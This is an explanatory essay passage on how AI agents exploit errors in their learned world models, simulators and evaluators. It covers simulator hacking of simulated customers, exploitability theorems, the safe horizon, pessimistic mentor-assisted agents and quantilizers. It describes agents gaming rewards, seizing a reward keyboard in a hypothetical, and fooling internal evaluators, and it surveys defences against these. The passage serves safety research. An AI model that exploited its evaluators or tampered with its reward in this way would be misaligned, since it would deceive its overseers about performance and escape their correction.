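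The researchers trained agents with the simulated customer at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. At 0.1, the customer's replies were more predictable, and the training reward rose faster and reached a higher level. But these agents got worse at τ²-Bench, a separate customer-service benchmark, while agents trained at 1.0 did not. The researchers call this problem *user-simulator hacking*. For example, an agent might learn phrases that get the simulated customer to give extra hints.

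Exploitation could explain why reward rises while performance elsewhere falls, but so could ordinary overfitting. An agent that practises on nearly identical conversations may do badly on new ones without having learned to exploit the simulator. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether the trained agent extracts more hints than an untrained one. τ²-Bench also uses a simulated customer, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do with real people.

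These studies report no comparable result for simulated environments. Training with DreamGym and Qwen-AgentWorld improved agents' performance in real environments, so any exploitation of simulator errors did not cancel the benefit of training, though it could have reduced it.

### Grounding, code and checks

One remedy is to tie the simulator to real experience. When Chen and colleagues removed DreamGym's retrieval of past experiences, success fell from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena. A short period of practice in the real environment helped more. With Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 real transitions added about 11 points on WebShop and 10 on ALFWorld. Such practice can also expose a false success, because the real shop gives no reward for the grey kettle.

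*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead trains the agent's own language model to predict what happens next, and rewards predictions that are close in meaning to what the real environment returned. Agents trained this way before ordinary reinforcement learning did better on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench than agents that skipped this step. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes periodic real trials so that an agent doesn't adopt a new skill that works only in simulation.

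Another remedy is to replace the simulator with executable code. In *LOGIGEN*, language models write the rules of a business, turn them into a database and create tasks by carrying them out. The agent succeeds only if

Σ (rows that differ between the final and target versions of each table) = 0,

ignoring details such as timestamps. If the agent orders the grey kettle, the order table contains the wrong product, and no confirmation message can change that. The researchers built over 2,000 such environments. Training in them, after a start on 3,000 correct demonstrations, raised the τ²-Bench score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 30.8% to 71.8%.

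Code can still be wrong, particularly when a language model writes it. If a rule lets customers claim the same refund twice, the agent can exploit it every time, because the program has no randomness. But a developer can find the rule and fix it permanently, which is much harder with an error spread across a neural network's weights. Coverage is a larger limitation, because a database can represent a shop's orders but nobody can program the whole web. *LOGIGEN* still needs a language model to play the customer. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by training agents with a language-model simulator and using fixed programs to check the state.

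Using several different simulators could make the agent less likely to act on an invented confirmation. If only one of three models misreads the advert, "Buy now" gets an average score of about 0.3 and the agent adds the blue kettle to the basket instead. However, language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions, as an ensemble of robot models can. WebDreamer and DreamGym each use one simulator at a time, so their results don't show how much using several different ones would help.

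An agent can also check the real page before it takes an irreversible action. WebDreamer executes the highest-scoring action, even if that action places an order. A shopping agent could instead put the item in the basket and pay only after a simple program has compared the item's name and price with the request. The agent would need this check only for actions it can't undo, because it can correct most other mistakes after seeing the next page. The check must use information from the shop, because a language model that invented the confirmation might also approve it.

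## When exploitation can be avoided in theory

The bounds for MBPO, MOReL and DreamGym limit how far a predicted return can be from the real one, but with realistic numbers they allow errors larger than any return the agent could earn. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks instead whether a model puts policies in the right order. Let J(π) be the real return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its predicted return. The model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two, π and π′, for which

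J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The vacuum cleaner's model that missed the loose cable fits this definition, because it ranks turbo suction in the study above turbo suction in the kitchen. The definition is less demanding than value equivalence, because only the order has to be right.

### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

The argument is shortest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the best and worst policies earn 10 and 0 in both the model and the environment. A third policy really earns 6, but the model predicts 4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies earns 5 on average in both. The model therefore ranks the third policy below the coin toss, even though the third policy really earns more. To avoid every such reversal, the model has to place each policy at exactly the right point between worst and best.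 Joar Skalse and colleagues used this argument for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), and it works the same way for world models.

Ordinary policies, which depend only on the current state, need a different proof. It compares the gradient of the real return with the gradient of the predicted return. Each gradient describes how the return changes when the policy changes slightly.

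For example, each extra percentage point of turbo might raise the cleaner's real return by 3 units in the kitchen and 1 in the study, while the model predicts 3 and 2. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, 2) point in similar directions, and more turbo in either room raises both the real and the predicted return. But if the cleaner uses turbo 1 point more in the kitchen and 2 points less in the study, its real return rises by 3 − 2 = 1, while its predicted return changes by 3 − 4 = −1. The old and new policies are therefore a reversed pair. A change like this exists whenever the two gradients point in even slightly different directions.

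The gradients can differ in length without causing a reversal. A model that overstates suction by a tenth everywhere has the gradient (3.3, 1.1), which is parallel to the real one. The proof also uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. For such functions, if the gradients are parallel throughout any small region of policies, they are parallel everywhere, and the model then ranks all policies correctly.

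A model is exploitable on any set that contains some policy together with all its slight variations, unless the model ranks every policy in the set correctly or all the policies have the same value, in the model or in reality. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain policies together with all their slight variations.

### Exploitable does not mean the choice is bad

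A model counts as exploitable if it reverses the true order of any two policies, even if the difference between them is tiny or the agent would never choose either. Suppose three plans actually earn 10, 4 and 3 points, and the model predicts 9, 3 and 4. The model ranks the last two in the wrong order, but the agent still picks the best plan. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the matching definition of reward hacking "particularly strict", and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lists the same strictness among its limitations.

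As with the optimizer's curse, errors do little harm if they are small compared with the differences between plans. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if every candidate plan's predicted value is within ε of the truth, the plan with the highest prediction is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. If the best plan leads by more than 2ε, the agent is certain to pick it, as in the example, where ε is 1 and the best plan leads by 6.

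### Reward hacking and finite sets of policies

Every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Take two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order, such as cleaning the kitchen (π) and driving at a mirror that the model mistakes for a doorway (π′). Define a new reward for each combination of state and action, equal to how much more often π′ really reaches it than π does. This reward is positive at the mirror and negative in the kitchen. An agent with a perfect world model and this reward would prefer the mirror, just as the agent with the faulty model and the correct reward did. This doesn't provide a way to fix exploitation, because writing the new reward requires knowing what both policies really do.

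An error in the world model can't always reproduce the effect of an error in the reward function. Suppose the intended reward function rewards pressing the left button, and a mistaken one rewards pressing the right button. The mistaken function reverses the ranking of the policies "always left" and "always right". An error in the model's predictions of what the buttons do can't reverse that ranking, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

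Skalse and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. For any reward function, some other reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. The two rankings differ only in which policies they treat as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor missing condition to this theorem and shows that the theorem has no general counterpart for world models.

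The counterexample has two rooms, each with one correct button that earns a point per step. One policy always presses the correct button, another always presses the wrong one, and a third presses the same button in both rooms, which is right in only one of them. The agent is equally likely to start in either room. No matter how it then moves between them, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third earns something in between. Every model therefore ranks the three policies identically, so no model can have a different but harmless ranking.

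Nothing in this example can be exploited. It rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that exploitation is common in finite sets. Even a small set of policies can still be exploitable, as the mirror and the kitchen show with a set of two. The paper does not establish which finite sets are safe.

### The simulation lemma

To limit the size of reversals, one needs to know how much a model can misjudge a policy. The standard answer is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 for work on exploration. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is never off by more than ε_R. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, over all states and actions. Then for every policy,

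|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

As in MBPO's bound, the second term contains the square of the effective horizon. At each step, the model can assign up to δ of the probability to the wrong state, which can make the predicted value of all later steps wrong. Because this can happen at every step, the total error can grow with the square of the horizon. Reward errors don't change which states the agent reaches, so their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon.

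Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some errors more than once. The usual proof adds another δ at every step, until the total exceeds 100% of the probability. But once a rollout has gone to the wrong state, it can't go wrong for the first time again. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining agreement survives each step, so after t steps the model and the environment still share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of their probability. This leads to a smaller bound,

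1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and a model with perfect rewards. No policy can earn more than 100.

| δ | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No general bound using only these quantities can be smaller, because some models have errors exactly this large. Suppose the cleaner earns 1 point per step until it falls down the stairs, and has a 1% chance of falling at each step. A model that omits the stairs predicts a return of 100, but the real return is about 50.3.

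Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that follows the model's favourite policy loses at most twice their bound.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* combines this result with a more tolerant definition. A model is *ε-exploitable* if it reverses the ranking of some pair of policies whose values differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality. The errors for the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound is no larger than ε, such a reversal is impossible.

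Solving for the effective horizon at which the bound equals ε gives the *safe horizon*,

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

ε is the tolerated reversal, in the same units as the return, and δ is again the model's largest transition error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent uses the true reward function. The guarantee holds for any set of policies as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most H. The paper also gives a simpler, more cautious shortcut, √(ε/δ). The next table uses ε = 1, the largest possible reward for one step.

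| δ | Safe horizon H | Largest discount factor | Shortcut √(ε/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.97 | 31.6 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

For ε = 1, the shortcut always gives a horizon exactly one step too short. The difference can be larger for other tolerances. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 37.4 steps, but the shortcut gives 31.6.

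The new definition alone would give weak protection. If a plan scores half a point higher than another in the model but is really 50 points worse, the definition doesn't count this as exploitation, because the difference in the model is below the tolerance. The safe horizon rules this out. Within it, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most ε, so choosing the policy with the higher estimate loses at most 2ε in true value.

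This requires far more accuracy than anyone has shown for a large world model. With DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps, δ would have to be at most about 0.000009 for ε = 1, and at most about 0.0003 even for a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum return.

A designer could shorten the horizon instead. The paper notes that Nan Jiang and co-workers recommended this in 2015 for agents with little data. But a shorter horizon also changes what the agent pursues. With a horizon of 11 steps, the reward for reaching a charging dock 50 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its full value.

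### Why the bound is hard to use

The largest obstacle is that δ is a worst case over every state and action. If the model is certain that the cleaner will pass through the mirror, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, however accurate the model is in the rest of the flat. The bound is therefore often far too cautious. In the paper's two exploitable three-state examples, where no policy can earn more than 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The theorem's upper bounds on them are 8.79 and 8.52, and the shortcut's are 81 and 64.

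Other versions of the lemma are less strict. The version in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) counts an error only to the extent that the policy visits that state and the error affects the value. Errors at the mirror then don't count for a policy that stays away from it, but the optimizer may well choose a policy that goes there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version that uses the average error on recorded data. This version, like MBPO's bound, needs an extra term for the change in policy.

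The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas robots have continuous positions. Total variation distance is a poor measure of error for continuous positions because if the real motion has no randomness and the model predicts a single position one millimetre off, the two distributions don't overlap and δ is 1.

Even in a finite problem, someone would have to measure δ. To be 95% sure that an unmodelled fall has a probability below 0.1% for one action in one state, the cleaner would need about 3,000 trials without a fall. A large model has far too many states to test this way, and the trials would risk the accidents the bound is meant to prevent.

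The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds that existing defences don't provide a standard test of whether a model ranks hazardous plans correctly. It adds that even a perfect ranking doesn't help if the planner never proposes a safe plan.

### Taking the worst case over plausible models

A different kind of guarantee doesn't require a model that is accurate everywhere. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) analyzes an agent that keeps every value function consistent with its data and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them assigns. If the true value function is among those kept, the score is never too high. The agent then does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, even if the data give no information about other policies. Its caution comes from considering all the value functions consistent with the data, rather than from a penalty like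 MOPO's.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same principle to an idealized agent in almost any environment. The agent starts with a countable set of weighted world models and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A number β, such as 0.95, sets its pessimism. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

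The cleaner in front of the mirror might have these three models, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| World model | Weight | Return from driving ahead | Return from cleaning the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway to a dirty room | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mirror | 25% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Doorway with a steep drop behind it | 5% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that averages over all three models drives ahead, because the average for driving ahead is about 0.66. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models, which together have 95% of the weight. The worst case for driving ahead is then 0.1, so it cleans the hall. With β = 0.6, it would consider only the first model and drive into the mirror.

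Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. Before acting, the agent randomly picks a world model and a guess about the mentor's policy, each according to its weight, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own best worst-case return plus a random positive amount, the agent defers, which means the mentor chooses the action. Suppose the agent's best worst-case return is 0.5, the mentor would earn 0.8, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with a probability of 15%. It also defers whenever its best worst-case return is 0.

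### What Cohen and Hutter prove

In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 point, tails earns half a point, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

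The safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a fall down the stairs. For an event E, the probability that the agent is ever the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c_E·w),

where w is the initial weight of the true world model. To define c_E, imagine a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number c_E is this second model's initial weight divided by w.

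Until E happens, every observation is equally likely under both models, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, the second model always stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case return of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or, if every plan scores 0, asks the mentor.

Nobody has to anticipate the event or describe it to the agent. The event only has to be simple enough to compute that the agent's set of models includes the second model. But the required pessimism can be extreme. With w = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act first for a while helps, because the observations increase the weight of the true model.

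The proof doesn't depend on E being bad, so enough pessimism also keeps the agent from being the first to do something useful, such as cleaning a room that no one has cleaned before.

Cohen and Hutter suggest, in an informal argument they don't claim is conclusive, that the agent would also be less inclined to tamper with its reward. The agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on which keys someone presses on a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. The pessimistic agent considers both possibilities, and seizing the keyboard earns little if the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction.

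### Assumptions and cost

All these results assume that the true environment is in the agent's set of models. The performance results also assume that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's guesses and that rewards never fall below some small positive number. Avoiding a catastrophe altogether also requires a mentor who won't cause it. The first assumption fails for an ensemble of neural networks that share an error, and taking the worst case among their predictions doesn't remove that error.

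There is also no limit on how long the agent may take to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that strong guarantees on total losses are impossible in general environments, because an agent can fall into a trap it can never escape.

The agent is impractical to build because its published algorithm goes through every possible future up to its planning horizon. With 3 actions, 10 possible combinations of observation and reward, and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ futures, and the agent must consider many world models for each. In a blog post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and questions how useful it would be at a level of pessimism known to be safe. A more pessimistic agent also needs more observations before it starts to act. Cohen suggests an approximation in which an opponent searches for a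 simple model that fits past observations but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. RAMBO does something similar with neural networks, but without the guarantee.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The agent acts alone in states close to ones where it has already asked, and otherwise asks again. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over its whole lifetime. This is hard because risk accumulates, and an agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe on each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

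*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to imitation. Dreamer 4's training penalizes the policy for departing from a learned imitation of human players. An imitator that is unsure what people would do may give some probability to actions they would never take, and the penalty then does little to discourage those actions. The paper recommends an imitator that, with high probability, never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrator would, and that uses the leftover probability to ask for help.

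## Whether a planner seeks out its model's errors

Most of the planners covered here carry out whichever plan gets the highest score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that in such a design, one part of the agent gains by fooling another. If they are right, a highly capable agent of this kind would deliberately look for errors in its model, and a somewhat better model would not stop it.

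### Turner's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An *actor* searches for the plan that an *evaluator* scores highest.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With 3 actions to choose from, there are 3.5 billion plans of 20 steps.
3. No evaluator that people can build will score all of those plans correctly.
4. The design therefore rewards the actor for finding plans that fool the evaluator.

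Turner illustrates this with two schoolchildren. One wants to work hard, while the other wants to carry out plans that his mental model of his mother would rate as hard work. If her crush on the gym teacher makes her rate any plan involving the gym a little too highly, the second child starts spending time at the gym. As he gets smarter, he finds larger flaws in her judgment, and his behaviour has less to do with work.

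The second child never tampers with anything. The evaluator can be a calculation inside the agent that nobody can alter, so the argument also applies to Everitt and colleagues' current-reward-function agents. Turner thinks the problem is just as bad for simple goals such as planting flowers, and recommends against using such designs for very capable AI.

### Testing the premises

Planners that use CEM or gradient descent fit the first premise because all they do is raise the score, but a trained policy may not. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view in an online exchange, gives the example of people rating a simulated robot's attempts at a backflip. Training on the ratings can produce a policy that does backflips without predicting a rating. Turner explicitly leaves training out of his argument. But a training algorithm also selects for whatever raises the score, which is how the Doom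 agent came to suppress fireballs without looking for a flaw in the simulation.

The second premise's arithmetic is correct, but the number of plans matters less than it seems to. If the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve, the optimizer's curse is at most 6.6 standard deviations for all 3.5 billion plans of 20 steps, and only 9.4 for plans twice as long. Turner worries about errors that don't follow a bell curve, such as an evaluator returning 10 million for a plan instead of the usual 8. An exhaustive search is certain to find such a plan even if there is only one, while a planner that tries 3,000 random plans has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. CEM and gradient descent can do better than random sampling because they use the scores to guide their search.

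One critic doubted that an agent's internal evaluator becomes easier to fool when the agent acts in a more open-ended world. Turner replied that more can happen in such a world. For example, a human judge is probably much harder to manipulate with a video-game position than with a real situation that plays on the judge's insecurities.

Turner accepts that the third premise needs a qualification, because an evaluator that gives 1 point to a single approved plan and 0 to every other plan can't be fooled. He therefore limits the claim to evaluators meant to find good plans that people could not have specified themselves. Even such an evaluator only has to avoid ranking a bad plan above the best good one, among the plans the actor can find. Turner is about 95% confident that people will not train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if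 the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the actor. These figures are his judgment, not experimental results. The failure of three successive kinds of defence for Go programs gives his view some support.

How likely an evaluator is to be exploited also depends on its role. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers a main AI system that relies on a second "helper" model. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, for instance when the helper is a tool that inspects the system for hidden goals. The risk also depends on how much computation the main system can use to develop an exploit. A world model is vulnerable because the planner maximizes a score computed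 directly from its predictions, but limited computation may keep it fairly safe, since most planners search for only seconds or minutes.

A planner seeks out its model's errors in the sense that its design gives a high score to any plan that fools the model, but it won't necessarily find such a plan. CEM's design rewards exploitation as much as any other planner's, yet CEM showed practically no gap between model and simulator in the PointMaze test.

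### Maximizing an evaluation or wanting an outcome

Foster's exchange was with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, and it produced a useful distinction. Suppose the evaluator consists of a predictor P̂, which says what a plan would lead to, and a scorer U, which says how good that would be. An agent could pursue either of two goals:

- a high evaluation, U(P̂(plan)),
- a high score for what really happens, U(P(plan)), where P is the real world.

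The second agent still has to choose with P̂, because it can't observe the future. The difference appears when it learns that P̂ is wrong. ("Wanting" an outcome here means only that the agent's decisions depend on what it expects to happen to that outcome.)

A hypothetical agent is choosing between two diamond mines. Its model predicts 100 diamonds from the north mine and 60 from the south mine. A geological report then shows that the model overrates the north mine, which holds about 20.

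| Agent | Mine it chooses after reading the report | What it does with an hour to study its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a high evaluation | North | Looks for plans that the model overrates even more |
| Wants diamonds | South | Looks for other errors and corrects them |

The first agent has made no mistake by its own standard, since the evaluation of the north mine is still 100. For the agent that wants diamonds, the same error is a danger worth paying to avoid. Suppose this agent has no report but suspects a 50% chance that the north mine holds 20 diamonds instead of 100. The north mine is then worth 60 on average, the same as the other mine. If a survey costs the equivalent of 5 diamonds, surveying first and then picking the better mine is worth (100 + 60)/2 − 5 = 75 on average.

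But the agent has to suspect an error before it can check for it. A reader of Turner's work described a child who wants to work hard, reads some popular neuroscience, and asks a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distractions. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that such an agent doesn't deliberately search for its own errors and would try to avoid them if it could. Wei Dai, another participant, objected that people often fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies, even though they consider only a few plans at a time. He suggested that an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas just as often.

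### When the agent wants the wrong thing

The agent that wants diamonds treats its scorer U as correct by definition. Shah's main reply is that if U is wrong, the agent would check its predictions carefully and still see nothing to correct. For example, if the trainers once rewarded the agent for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds, the agent may now want pictures. Or it may have learned to want pretty, transparent rocks, and later cover everything in quartz.

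Shah argues that to prevent this, the trainers have to judge the agent's plans accurately during training. But trainers who can do that already have the reliable evaluator that the other design needs. In his view, both designs face the same underlying problem. He admits that the argument is loose, since a fairly good evaluator might be enough to instil the right values but not to withstand an actor trying to fool it.

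Foster counted the difficulties differently, arguing that designers of an agent that maximizes evaluations have to both instil the intended goal and build an evaluator the agent can't exploit. With an agent that wants diamonds, they only have to instil the goal, because the agent then has its own reasons to improve its predictions. Foster and Shah ended close to agreement that neither design is obviously better. Foster still found the agent that wants diamonds more promising. Shah, if forced to choose, leaned towards the one that maximizes evaluations, partly because people don't yet know exactly what they would want an AI to value.

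Steven Byrnes, who thinks human brains choose plans in roughly the way Turner warns against, objected that Turner's argument really applies to evaluators that are simple and never updated. He argued that if an evaluator compares each plan with a billion stored patterns, losing a few of them would hardly matter. Like Shah, he thinks that an agent whose idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's is exploiting an error from the programmer's point of view. After they talked, Turner blamed much of the disagreement on his own unclear writing. He now specifies that his argument concerns agents that optimize only or mainly the evaluator's output.

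Shah's objection is strongest for errors about what counts as good. In most of the robot and game experiments, the designers supplied a correct reward, but the learned model mispredicted what would happen. An agent that wanted the real outcome would have a reason to correct such errors.

### A search that cannot doubt its model

Neither description fits an ordinary planner well. CEM would also choose the north mine after the report arrived, but only because the report can't affect the score. The program contains the model's predictions but no information about their reliability, so it can't welcome an error or worry about one. If its developers retrained the model on the report, CEM would choose the south mine without resistance.

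Shah makes a similar point, which Foster conceded, about agents that never reflect on their evaluator. Such an agent has no "true" evaluation that its own could differ from, so it isn't working against itself, whatever its designers think of the results.

Saying that CEM "seeks out" errors therefore only describes what its selection tends to produce. This matters for safety because a fixed search will not look for new ways to exploit its model or hide the ones it has found, although it will send the robot to the wrong mine just as reliably.

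Some systems represent uncertainty about their predictions. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, MOPO's policy would keep digging in the south mine indefinitely. Ni and colleagues' agent might try the north mine and learn from the result, so it comes closer to pursuing the outcome.

### Quantilizers

Another approach keeps the agent's goal unchanged but limits how hard it searches. In the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one commenter could not think of a scalable reinforcement learning agent that would not search for inputs that fool its own value function. An agent that picks among plans resembling past successes might be an exception. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this idea precise as the *quantilizer*, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement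 gives the example of a maximizer whose goal is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, a source of random plans that people already trust, such as recordings of people steering a robot vacuum cleaner. It ranks the plans by predicted return, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. If the base distribution gives a plan the probability b, the quantilizer gives it either 0 or b/q. For any cost that is never negative,

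expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The proof doesn't use the ranking at all, so the limit holds however wrong the world model is.

Suppose trusted plans for the vacuum cleaner collect 100 grams of dirt on average, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 grams. One plan in 10,000 sends the cleaner down the stairs. Assume the worst case, in which the model predicts ordinary plans correctly but gives these few the highest scores.

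| Method | Average dirt if the cleaner doesn't fall | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random trusted plan (q = 1) | 100 g | 0.01% |
| q = 0.1 | 135 g | 0.1% |
| q = 0.01 | 153 g | 1% |
| q = 0.001 | 168 g | 10% |
| Take the highest-scoring plan | – | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in q makes a fall ten times as likely, while the gain in dirt gets smaller with each cut. *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* describes choosing q as trading capability for safety, based on how much risk the user will accept.

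Scoring every possible plan would be impractical, but drawing 100 plans from the base distribution and executing the highest-scoring one gives a similar guarantee. A plan must be among the 100 draws to be chosen, so its probability of being executed is at most 100 times its probability under the base distribution. CEM loses this guarantee after its first round, when it starts sampling around the highest-scoring plans from the previous round.

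The most common objection is that a suitable base distribution may not exist. Random motor commands almost never clean a room, and recordings of people cover only what people already do. Turner asks whether any combination of base distribution and q would mostly produce real diamonds. If one plan in a million is excellent and one in 10,000 only appears to be even better, the top ten-thousandth consists almost entirely of the misleading plans. A smaller q doesn't help, because those plans rank above the excellent ones.

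The limit on expected harm is also weaker than it looks when a plan's effects are large and hard to foresee. An action may have distant consequences that are sometimes very good and sometimes very bad, and that cancel out on average. The guarantee applies only to the harms, counted without the benefits that offset them, and their expected total may already be enormous before the quantilizer multiplies it.

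Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. A quantilizer that chooses a whole plan with q = 0.1 can make a disastrous plan at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If it chooses each of five steps separately with the same q, it can make a disastrous sequence up to 100,000 times as likely.

Another critic considers quantilizers a failure because they amount to a perfect optimizer limited to strategies with very short descriptions (about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01). On this view, the safety comes from making the agent weak. Wei Dai raised the related concern that any agent that doesn't maximize would lose a fair economic contest with a maximizer. Turner thinks the maximizer would lose, because it has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search.
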